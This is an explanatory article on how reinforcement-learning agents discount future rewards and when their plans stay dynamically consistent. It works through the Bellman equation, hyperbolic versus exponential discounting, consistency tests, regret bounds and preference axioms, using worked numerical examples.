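# Time aggregation of rewards and dynamic consistency in AI agents

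## How an agent adds up future rewards, and what it means to keep to a plan

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building agents, which are systems that make decisions one after another. At each step the agent takes an action and then receives a number, called the reward, that scores what has just happened. An action may lower the reward now but lead to higher rewards later, so the agent needs an aggregation rule, which turns a sequence of rewards into one number, to compare plans. Depending on this rule, an agent may rank its plans the same way as time passes, or it may adopt a plan and abandon it partway through despite learning nothing new.

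The question comes from economics. In 1937, Paul Samuelson valued a stream of income by adding up the utility of each moment, with weights that shrink at a constant rate. He remarked that someone who decided afresh at every instant would still spend as first planned. Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson wanted the formula mainly to measure utility. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who is free to reconsider will follow the original plan when everything turns out as expected. He found that the person generally will not, unless the weights shrink at a constant rate.

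### A decision problem small enough to work by hand

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses an example about a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a small negative reward, exercising gives a large negative reward, and the benefit comes last.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
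| Undecided | Buy a membership | −1 | Member |
| Undecided | Go home | 0 | End |
| Member | Exercise | −16 | Fit |
| Member | Go home | 0 | End |
| Fit | Enjoy the benefits | 30 | End |

A state is a description of the agent's situation. A table like this one, which lists the states, the actions open in each, the rewards, and the probability of each next state, defines a Markov decision process. In the gym every action has a single certain result, so all the probabilities are 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption is less restrictive than it seems because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out, a designer can include whatever matters about the past in the state.

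A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. "Buy if undecided, exercise if a member" is a policy for the gym. It is stationary because it ignores the date.

The return is the number that the aggregation rule gives for one sequence of rewards. In the standard case it is a discounted sum:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. This is exponential discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits has a return of −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9. Going home at once has a return of 0, and buying a membership only to go home has a return of −1. Saying that an agent prefers one plan to another means only that the first has the higher return, and implies nothing about feelings.

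When chance is involved, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a state under a policy is the probability-weighted average of the returns from that state onward. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value first among practical pitfalls. Confusing the two would be a mistake in the gym example, where exercising has the worst reward in the table but is part of the best plan.

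### Why an agent can plan backwards

One way to find the best policy is to list every possible plan and compare them. This soon becomes impractical, since two actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million sequences. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, observed that the full list is far more than an agent needs. It can act well now with just a rule that picks the action for whatever state it is in.

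The discounted sum makes such a rule easy to compute, because it contains a smaller copy of itself:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Taking averages over what may happen next, and choosing the best action, turns this into the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

$V(s)$ is the best value the agent can get from state $s$, $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ there, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. If the agent knows the values of the possible next states, it needs to compare only the actions available in its current state.

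The agent can therefore start at the end and work backward. In the gym with $\gamma = 0.9$, the Fit state is worth 30. A member can go home for 0 or exercise for −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, so the right action is to exercise and the Member state is worth 11. From the Undecided state, buying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9 and going home is worth 0, so the agent buys. This answer matches the sum over the whole plan, even though the agent never looked more than one step ahead. In a problem with ten states, two actions and 20 steps, the same procedure takes about 400 small comparisons in place of the million sequences. If a problem has no last step, the agent can start with a guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly until they settle.

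Bellman's justification is the principle of optimality, which says that whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal policy must itself be optimal from the state that decision led to. The principle holds for the discounted sum because today's calculation counts the future as $\gamma$ times the same quantity that the agent will maximise tomorrow, and multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change a ranking. If the agent's weights today ranked tomorrow's options differently from its weights tomorrow, it would not choose tomorrow the continuation that is best by today's weights.

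### Keeping to a plan

Dynamic consistency is the absence of that conflict: the agent ranks the options for a later choice the same way beforehand and when the choice arrives. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, put it formally. Take any two sequences that begin with the same outcome $c_t$ today and differ afterwards, and write $U_t$ for the agent's valuation on day $t$. The agent is consistent if

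$$U_t(c_t, c_{t+1}, \dots) \ge U_t(c_t, c'_{t+1}, \dots) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad U_{t+1}(c_{t+1}, \dots) \ge U_{t+1}(c'_{t+1}, \dots)$$

The standard counterexample uses hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay $t$ the weight $1/(1+kt)$. Suppose an agent can have 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31 days, and $k$ is 1 per day, a very steep rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. Today the 100 dollars are worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the 110 dollars are worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the 100 dollars are available immediately and worth 100, while the 110 dollars are still a day away and worth 55, so the agent takes the 100 dollars.

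| Days until the 100 dollars | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110, a day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 110 |
| 20 | 4.76 | 5.00 | 110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | neither |
| 5 | 16.67 | 15.71 | 100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | 100 |

When the smaller sum is a month away, waiting the extra day raises the divisor from 31 to 32. This lowers the value by about 3 per cent, which the extra ten dollars easily cover. On the day the smaller sum is due, waiting the extra day raises the divisor from 1 to 2, which halves the value. The ranking flips when the smaller sum is nine days away, and this change, caused only by the passage of time, is called a preference reversal.

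An exponential discounter cannot change its choice like this, because an extra day's delay always reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. It compares 100 with 110$\gamma$ whether the money is a month away or available now. If $\gamma$ is above about 0.91 it waits, and if $\gamma$ is below that it takes the 100. In both cases it can announce its choice a month ahead and keep to it.

Inconsistency is a property of the aggregation rule, and an agent can have an inconsistent rule without ever having broken a plan, because it may not yet have faced a choice that would make it do so. Had the later sum been 300 dollars, the hyperbolic agent would have planned to wait and then waited, since 150 is more than 100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, therefore call a way of discounting consistent only if, in every environment, the policy that is best by the agent's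 earlier weights picks the same actions from the later time on as the policy that is best by its later weights.

### Changing a plan for a reason

Suppose the agent plans to wait for the 110 dollars, but the payer goes bankrupt on day 29 and the agent takes the 100 instead. The agent is still consistent, because on day 0 it would already have ranked "wait, unless the payer fails" first among its plans. A policy includes such contingencies because it assigns an action to every state that might arise. An agent is consistent if, on reaching a state, it still ranks the options as it earlier ranked them for that state. Strotz left out uncertainty, so a change of plan in his analysis could not be a response to news.

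They are easy to mix up all the same, because a hyperbolic curve can itself come from missing information. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe the case. Imagine that an offer may lapse before the agent collects, with a constant risk per day, and that the agent does not know how large the risk is. It averages over the possibilities. If its uncertainty has a certain standard shape (a gamma distribution), the chance that the offer survives to day $t$ is

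$$S(t) = \frac{1}{(1 + t/\beta_0)^{\alpha_0}}$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ describe what the agent believes at the start. With both set to 1, this is exactly the curve $1/(1+t)$ of the dollar example, and on day 0 the agent has exactly the same preferences: 110 dollars in 31 days over 100 in 30, but 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow.

On day 30 the two agents choose differently. An offer that has lasted a month is probably a safe one, so the uncertain agent has lowered its estimate of the risk. It now puts the chance that the offer lasts one more day at $S(31)/S(30)$, or 31/32, up from one half on day 0. The 110 dollars are therefore worth about 106.6 to it, which is more than 100, so it waits as planned. It keeps its plan *because* it now discounts much less for a one-day delay than it did on day 0. The plain hyperbolic discounter applies the same curve afresh each day, without taking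 into account how long the offer has lasted, so it breaks its plan and takes the 100 dollars.

This matters for anyone who tries to detect inconsistency by asking questions. In the experiments on people that Frederick and colleagues review, the reversals all appeared within a single sitting. Subjects preferred 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but also preferred 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. As Frederick and colleagues note in a footnote, concluding that these subjects would change their minds a month later requires assuming that they will discount by the same curve then. The agent with the uncertain risk would give the same answers in one sitting but would not change its mind a month later.

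### The objective, the planner and the learned policy

When people say that an agent "uses" hyperbolic discounting, they may mean that a designer wrote down the formula, that the agent repeats the calculation at every step, or that it learned to behave that way in training. One of these can be true without the others, even in the training environment.

The objective is the designer's formula, here a sum of rewards with weights $1/(1+t)$. Counted from the Undecided state, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits has a return of −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going home has a return of 0, and buying and then going home has a return of −1, so the objective ranks the three plans unambiguously.

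A planner that applies this formula at every step, counting delay from the present moment, buys the membership because 1 is the best return on offer. Once it is a member, it recalculates. Exercise is now immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is worth 0. It goes home, and its return from the start, by the same formula it maximised at each step, is −1, the worst of the three. Planning backwards with the Bellman equation does not work here either, because the exercise and its benefit add 2 to the plan's value at the start but are worth −1 in the Member state, and no positive discount factor can turn −1 into 2.

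Impatience alone does not cause the problem. An exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.5$ also halves the value of a reward one step away, and it too would go home if it were a member. But it values the full plan at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 from the start, so it never buys the membership.

Lattimore and Hutter give a harsher example. Their agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and keeps rising towards 1. The agent counts only rewards at the present step and the next one. At every step, stopping at the next step looks better than stopping now, so the agent never stops and collects nothing. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same flaw in principle, but that it seems to cause serious trouble rarely in practice, presumably because few games have this pattern of rewards.

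Replanning at every step in this way, often called naive replanning, is only one way to use the formula. An agent that precommits to its first plan goes to the gym and gets 1, while an agent that follows an equilibrium policy, which takes into account what its later selves will do, stays at home and gets 0. As Skalse and Abate point out, "the best policy" no longer has a single meaning once preferences shift over time, so a discount function alone does not determine how the agent behaves.

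A planner needs the table of probabilities and rewards, which nobody has in most real problems, so the agent learns from experience instead. Training produces a policy, which is a table or neural network that maps each state to an action. Unless the designer has added a search procedure, the finished agent doesn't compute returns. Whether it exercises or goes home as a gym member depends on how training scored that choice. If training scored whole episodes from their first step, exercising scores higher, and the agent goes to the gym every time despite its hyperbolic objective. Going home scores higher if training scored each state as though time began there.

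This has already caused trouble in research on discounting. Fedus and colleagues approximated hyperbolic discounting by solving the problem for many exponential discount factors and combining the results. Schultheis and colleagues later objected that, because the resulting policy does not vary with time, it fails to model preference reversals, which were much of the reason for interest in hyperbolic discounting.

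An agent trained on an exponential objective can also appear to abandon a plan. It may buy a gym membership and then go home because its estimate of the Member state is poor. An observer who saw only that run could not tell the agent from a hyperbolic replanner, or from one that was injured on the way to the gym.

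## Checking whether a discount function keeps plans consistent

An agent's discount weights show whether it discounts consistently, which a single run cannot. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives a test that uses only these weights. The test applies to any agent that adds up weighted rewards, including one whose weights change as it gets older.

At age $k$ the agent stands at date $k$ and has a list of weights, one for each date from then on. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that it gives, at age $k$, to a reward at date $t$. The value of a plan at age $k$ is

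$$V_k = d^k_k\, r_k + d^k_{k+1}\, r_{k+1} + d^k_{k+2}\, r_{k+2} + \dots$$

Samuelson's formula is the special case in which the weight depends only on the delay, $t-k$. Lattimore and Hutter let the weight depend on more than the delay, partly because people seem to look further ahead as they grow up, from planning for months as children to thinking about retirement as adults.

The agent is consistent exactly when, for every age $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

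$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for every date } t \ge k$$

For the dates that remain, every later list of weights must be the first list multiplied by a constant. Suppose the first list gives dates 3, 4 and 5 the weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If the agent's weights for these dates are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 when it reaches date 3, it passes the check, because each weight has halved. If they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, it fails, because only the weight for date 4 has changed.

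### Why the lists must be rescalings of each other

One direction of the proof is short. If the later list is $\alpha_k$ times the first, then every plan's remaining value at age $k$ is $\alpha_k$ times the value the first list gives it. Since $\alpha_k$ is positive, the plans keep the same order. This also holds when rewards are random, because multiplying every return by $\alpha_k$ multiplies the average return by $\alpha_k$.

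Conversely, if some later list is *not* a rescaling of the first, there is always a choice whose options the two lists rank differently. If a date has some weight in one list and none in the other, one such choice is between a reward of 1 on that date and no reward. The reward is better under one list, and the two options tie under the other.

If the lists have their zeros in the same places, there must be two dates, $t_1$ and a later $t_2$, whose relative weights differ between the lists. Offer the agent a reward of $r$ at $t_1$ or a reward of 1 at $t_2$. By the first list the earlier reward is better when

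$$r > \frac{d^1_{t_2}}{d^1_{t_1}}$$

and by the list of age $k$ it is better when $r$ exceeds the same ratio computed from that list. The two ratios differ, so any $r$ between them reverses the agent's preference.

The choice between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31 is an example of this. With weights of $1/(1+\text{delay})$, the ratio of day 31's weight to day 30's is 31/32 when evaluated on day 0 and 1/2 when evaluated on day 30. The ratio of the payments, 100/110, is about 0.91, which lies between them. If the later payment stays at 110 dollars, any earlier payment between 55 and about 106.56 dollars produces the same reversal.

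### Weights by delay and weights by date

Strotz distinguished between two reasons for the weight he might give to drinking champagne next September 26, which were how far off the day was and that it was his birthday. The weight would change as the day came closer if it depended on the distance, but not if it depended on the date.

Take weights by delay first, and write $w(0), w(1), w(2), \dots$ for them. At age 1 the agent gives dates 2, 3 and 4 the weights $w(1)$, $w(2)$ and $w(3)$. At age 2 it gives the same dates $w(0)$, $w(1)$ and $w(2)$. To pass the test, it needs a single number $\alpha$ with

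$$w(0) = \alpha\, w(1), \qquad w(1) = \alpha\, w(2), \qquad w(2) = \alpha\, w(3), \qquad \dots$$

Each weight is therefore the previous weight divided by $\alpha$. Setting $\gamma = 1/\alpha$ gives $w(t) = \gamma^t w(0)$, which is exponential discounting. So when weights depend on delay alone, only exponential discounting is consistent. Strotz proved this theorem in continuous time. He explained that if 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, then the decision about how to divide consumption between them is the same in 1956 and 1957.

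A discount function passes the check if its weights depend only on the date, whatever their shape. If the agent gives date $t$ the same weight $d_t$ at every age, all its lists of weights are the same on the dates that remain, so $\alpha_k$ is always 1. Every consistent agent has weights like these, up to a rescaling at each age.

Samuelson's formula excludes power discounting, which gives date $t$ a weight of $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. With $\beta = 2$, a reward one step away counts for 25 per cent as much as an immediate one at date 1, 83 per cent at date 10, and 98 per cent at date 100. At date 100, about half of the remaining weight lies within the next hundred steps, so the agent's planning horizon is roughly equal to its age. The agent keeps growing more patient but never abandons a plan, because the weights it set at the start already include this growth.

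Lattimore and Hutter are interested in this for a practical reason. An agent may have to learn by trial which of several options gives the most reward. With a constant $\gamma$, it has no incentive to experiment beyond a certain point, because the benefit of knowing more would come too late to count for much. It can then keep choosing an inferior option indefinitely. A horizon that lengthens as the agent ages can keep it experimenting for longer.

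Even a hyperbolic discount function keeps plans consistent if it depends on the date rather than the delay. With weights of $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ is counted from day 0, the 100 dollars are worth 3.23 and the 110 dollars 3.44 on both day 0 and day 30, so the agent waits. *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* (Drouhin, 2009) uses examples of consistent hyperbolic functions to counter the common belief, usually credited to Strotz, that only exponential discounting is consistent. These examples don't contradict Strotz's theorem, which concerns functions of delay. In continuous time, *Non-stationary additive utility and time consistency* (Drouhin, 2020) proves that an additive objective is consistent if and only if it splits into one factor for the date of decision and another for the date of consumption. These factors correspond to $\alpha_k$ and $d_t$.

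The drawback of using dates is that the agent needs a clock, and somebody has to choose when it starts. Offered 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow, the date-based hyperbolic agent takes the 100 on day 0 but waits on day 30, so two copies switched on a month apart would answer the same offer differently.

Planning backward still works. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses weights $\gamma_k$ that depend on the date and divides the return by $\Gamma_t$, the total weight still to come:

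$$R_t = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k = \frac{\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} R_{t+1}}{\Gamma_t}$$

The right-hand side gives a Bellman equation in which the discount factor, $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$, may change from one date to the next. With exponential weights, it is always $\gamma$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values on a comparable scale as the weights shrink. It only rescales the values, so it cannot affect consistency.

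### Running the test on common rules

The table compares an agent's weights for dates 2, 3 and 4 at ages 1 and 2. With the fixed lifetime, the agent counts rewards up to date 3. With the moving horizon, it counts rewards at the present step and the next one, so $H = 2$.

| Rule | Weights at age 1 | Weights at age 2 | Multiplier for each date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, any | passes |
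| Moving horizon, $H = 2$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, none, any | fails |
| Hyperbolic by delay, $1/(1+\text{delay})$ | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 | fails |
| Exponential, $\gamma = 1/2$ | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 2, 2, 2 | passes |
| Power by date, $t^{-2}$ | 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | 1, 1, 1 | passes |

Checking two ages is enough to show that a rule fails, but a rule passes only if the check holds at every age. It does for the three rules that pass here. A drawback of a fixed lifetime is that the designer must know in advance when the agent's life will end.

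The sum of hyperbolic weights, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, also grows without limit. If an environment keeps giving rewards forever, many plans have infinite value and the agent cannot rank them. Lattimore and Hutter therefore either restrict the environments or raise the denominator to a power slightly above 1. The higher power makes the sum finite, but the modified weights still fail the consistency test.

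In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting on a planning agent that knew the rules of a small decision problem. The agent behaved as the theory predicts, provided its search settings were suitable. A planner that searches poorly can depart from its own plans even when its discount function passes the consistency check.

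The moving horizon is the most harmful of these rules. Like the fixed lifetime, it gives every reward a weight of 1 or 0, but its cut-off moves forward with the agent. In the stopping problem described earlier, stopping at step $t$ gives a reward of $t/(t+1)$, which grows with $t$. An agent with $H = 2$ postpones stopping forever and receives nothing.

| Step | Reward for stopping now | Reward for stopping at the next step |
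|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 (higher by 0.0001) |

The agent changes its plan because its discount function fails the test. At step 1 it gives no weight to step 3, so it ignores the 0.750 available there and plans to stop at step 2. At step 2 the weight on step 3 rises from 0 to 1, so the agent postpones stopping.

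A longer moving horizon does not help. With $H = 1000$, the best stopping point is always the last one in view, 999 steps away, so the agent never reaches it. With a fixed lifetime of 100 steps, the agent waits until step 100 and collects 100/101. An exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans at the start to stop at step 3. At step 3, stopping gives a reward of 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent stops as planned.

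### What nearly consistent weights can cost

Real agents rarely satisfy the condition exactly, because computers round numbers and planners search only so far ahead. Lattimore and Hutter bound the damage. They define regret as the value of the agent's original plan minus the value of what it does when it replans at every step, with both values taken by its first list. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The distance between neighbouring lists is the sum of their differences over the dates that both cover:

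$$\Delta_{k,k+1} = \sum_{i \ge k+1} \left| d^k_i - d^{k+1}_i \right|$$

Choose a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $t$ be the first date from which all later rewards together can add no more than $\varepsilon$ to the value by the first list. Then

$$\text{regret} \le \varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \Delta_{k,k+1}$$

Let plan $k$ mean "replan until age $k$, then keep to the plan of that age". Plan 1 is the original plan, and plan $t$ matches the replanning agent until date $t$. The gap is the amount by which plan 1 beats plan $t$ under the first list. Switching to the second list changes this gap by at most $\Delta_{1,2}$, because no two rewards differ by more than 1. Under the second list, plan 2 is at least as good as plan 1, so replacing plan 1 with plan 2 cannot shrink the gap. Repeating these two steps for each later age ends with plan $t$ compared with itself, where the gap is zero.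 The original gap is therefore at most the sum of the distances between successive lists. Whatever happens after date $t$ adds at most $\varepsilon$.

The bound is most useful after the lists have been rescaled to match as closely as possible. If exponential weights are counted from the present, they differ from one age to the next by a factor of $1/\gamma$, so the distance between the lists is positive even though the agent is consistent. Rescaling the weights to $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the date, makes the lists identical and the bound zero.

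Rounding is harmless. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent recomputes its weights at every step, with an error of at most one part in ten million in each weight. The distances then add up to about 0.002 over an unlimited run, while the agent could collect as much as 99 in reward.

Cutting off the search at depth $N$ makes an exponential discounter inconsistent, because each step adds one new date to the search. When the agent moves from age $k$ to age $k+1$, the new date has weight $\gamma^{k+N}$. The bound is therefore the sum of the weights from date $N+1$ to date $2N$.

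| $\gamma$ | Search depth $N$ | Bound on regret | Highest possible value by the first, shortened list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.04 | 5.86 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.05 | 8.95 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 23.7 | 39.1 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.65 | 98.3 |

A depth of 50 is ample when $\gamma$ is 0.9 but guarantees very little when $\gamma$ is 0.99, because the guarantee depends on how much weight lies just beyond the cut-off. Without discounting, the bound is $N$, which grows with depth. This matches the stopping problem, where looking further ahead did not help. The bound also excludes the separate loss from rewards that the shortened first list never counted.

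Lattimore and Hutter show by example that the bound is almost tight. Each list in their example gives a weight of 0 to the present step, 1 to every later step up to a final date, and 0 after that, except that the last list also puts a tiny weight on one further date. Neighbouring lists differ at hardly more than one date.

Suppose the final step is 101, and from step 2 onward the agent can switch to a stream that gives a reward at every remaining step. Each reward is 0.999 if the agent switches at step 2, 0.999999 if it switches at step 3, and slightly more for each further delay. At step 1, the best plan is to switch at step 2 and collect 100 rewards, worth 99.9 in total. But at step 2 the immediate reward has no weight, so waiting one more step appears to lose nothing and to improve all the later rewards. The agent keeps waiting until the stream is over. Its regret is 99.9, just under the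 bound of 100.002. A small shift in the weights at every step can therefore lose an agent nearly all its reward over a long run, so a designer needs to keep the sum of the shifts small.

### Discounting as the chance of surviving

One way to explain the discount weights, which we have taken as given so far, is that the agent may not survive to collect later rewards. If it survives each step with a known probability $\gamma$, its chance of surviving $t$ steps is $\gamma^t$, and multiplying a reward at step $t$ by that chance gives exponential discounting.

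If the probability is unknown, the curve can be hyperbolic, as it was for the agent whose offer might lapse. The simplest case is that every value of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of surviving $t$ steps is then the average of $\gamma^t$:

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t \, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

The curve flattens at long delays because the average there comes almost entirely from safe environments. After ten steps, an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ has about one chance in a thousand of having survived, while an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ has about six in ten.

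Peter Sozou derived the result in 1998 using the hazard rate $\lambda$, the risk per unit of time, where $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$. As Fedus, Gelada and colleagues recount in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), averaging the discount curves over an exponential distribution of hazard rates with mean $k$ gives $1/(1+kt)$. When $k = 1$, $\gamma$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Because the hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential ones, Fedus and colleagues could approximate it by combining many discount factors.

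The agent whose offer might lapse kept its plan because it lowered its estimate of the risk as time passed. The test shows that an agent of this kind is consistent in every choice, not only in that one. After $n$ steps, Bayes' rule turns the uniform distribution over $\gamma$ into one with density $(n+1)\gamma^n$, which leans towards high values. The chance of surviving $t$ more steps becomes

$$(n+1)\int_0^1 \gamma^{n+t} \, d\gamma = \frac{n+1}{n+t+1}$$

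To apply the test, let $s = n+t$ be the date counted from the start. The updated weight on date $s$ is $(n+1)/(s+1)$, which is $n+1$ times the original weight, $1/(s+1)$. Every later list of weights is a rescaling of the first, so the agent is consistent.

An agent that restarts the discount curve at date $n$ gives date $s$ the weight $1/(1+s-n)$. These weights are not a constant multiple of the first list, so the agent fails the check. A designer who wants the consistent version must include in the state a count of how long the agent has been running.

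The same argument works for any survival curve $S(t)$, not only the hyperbola. The chance of reaching date $s$ after surviving to date $n$ is $S(s)/S(n)$, and dividing by $S(n)$ rescales the chance of reaching every later date by the same factor. Halevy (2005) proves the general result in *Diminishing Impatience*. If an agent discounts for both delay itself and the risk of not surviving, and updates that risk by Bayes' rule, it is consistent if and only if its discounting for delay is exponential. The risk can follow any pattern.

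In an example from Halevy, one in five promises is worthless, and the agent cannot tell whether the one it has been offered is good. The agent does not discount for delay. It takes a certain 100 dollars today over a promised 110 tomorrow, which is worth only 88 on average. If both sums are a month or more away, they carry the same risk and are worth 80 and 88, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the month is up and the 100 dollars are on offer, the agent knows that the promise is good. The 110 dollars are now worth 110, so it waits as planned.

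This defence of hyperbolic weights works only if $\gamma$ stands for a risk. If a planner instead averages over discount factors because it is unsure how patient it ought to be, it learns nothing about that by surviving another day. It therefore keeps the same average and restarts the discount curve each day, so it can reverse its earlier plans. Halevy notes that Omar Azfar made this point about a model by Martin Weitzman, in which the discount rate is constant but unknown and choices are inconsistent.

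Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, observe that "hyperbolic discounting" can mean either a difference in preference between two problems, one with near rewards and one with distant rewards, or a change of preference within one problem as time passes. Sozou's model explains only the first. Dasgupta and Maskin also say that within a single problem it predicts the opposite change, towards more patience as the choice approaches. That does not follow for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, because surviving to date $n$ raises the values of both options by the same factor, $1/S(n)$, so their order stays the same.

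Their own explanation concerns *when* a reward arrives. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more and will probably ripen later, though either fruit might ripen early. At first, watching the blackberries may be the better choice, partly because they could ripen early. As days pass and they do not, the chance of early ripening fades, and the bird loses more from this with the blackberries than with the raspberries because the blackberries are worth more. At some point the raspberries become the better choice. The bird then switches because it has learned that the fruit is still unripe, although to an observer the switch looks just like a preference reversal. The bird could have planned from the start to move to the raspberries if nothing had ripened by then.

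## What consistency requires of preferences in general

The test of discount weights applies only to agents that add up weighted rewards. A designer can make the weaker assumption that the agent has consistent preferences between uncertain futures. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that the value of a plan must still be a reward plus a discounted value of what comes next. But the discount may depend on the state and the action, and it may exceed 1.

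### From preferences to a Bellman equation

Pitis's agent ranks prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. A prospect covers everything that might happen, whereas a record of events would leave out the risks the agent ran and escaped. The agent also ranks lotteries, which give one prospect or another with known probabilities. Pitis assumes the ranking does not depend on the date or on how the agent reached the starting state, and calls this Markov preference.

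The preferences must satisfy four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z with the same odds.
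- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, the agent is indifferent between Y and some lottery between X and Z.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent with such preferences acts as if it gave each prospect a number, its utility, and chose the lottery with the highest average utility. Only the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale, so if two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

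Pitis adds an axiom of dynamic consistency. Write $a\Pi$ for the plan of taking action $a$ now and following policy $\Pi$ afterwards, and $T(s,a)$ for the lottery over next states that the action produces. For any two policies $\Pi$ and $\Omega$,

$$(s, a\Pi) \succ (s, a\Omega) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad (T(s,a), \Pi) \succ (T(s,a), \Omega)$$

where $\succ$ means that the agent prefers the left-hand side. The first ranking comes before the action. The second comes after it, but before the agent sees which state it has reached. The Bellman equation then follows in four steps.

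1. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, every prospect has a utility $U(s,\Pi)$.
2. Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$. There are now two ways to score a continuation $\Pi$: by $U(s,a\Pi)$, before the action, and by the average of $U(s',\Pi)$ over the possible next states $s'$, after it.
3. By dynamic consistency, the two scores put all continuations in the same order. This includes lotteries between continuations, because a policy may choose at random.
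4. The two scores therefore differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. Call the multiple $\Gamma(s,a)$ and the constant $R(s,a)$:

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U(s', \Pi)\big]$$

Neither number depends on $\Pi$, because the argument fixed only the state and the action.

The last step uses lotteries. Suppose three continuations have utilities of 0, 50 and 100 after the action. The agent is then indifferent between the second and a coin toss between the other two. If their utilities before the action were 10, 30 and 90, the toss would have an expected utility of 50 and the agent would prefer it to the second continuation, which is inconsistent with its later indifference. Utilities of 10, 50 and 90 would be consistent, and they equal a reward of 10 plus the later utilities multiplied by a discount of 0.8.

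The earlier test had the same form. It required every later list of weights to be a positive multiple of the first. Those weights depended only on dates, so the multiple could change only with the agent's age. Here the multiple can also change with where the agent is and what it does.

### A walk that no fixed discount factor fits

Pitis shows with an example that this extra freedom matters. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to some walks that change level:

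| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path, jump to low at once | 80 |
| Middle path, stay one step, then jump to low | 70 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path, jump to middle and then to low at once | 70 |
| High path, stay one step, then jump down twice | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 |

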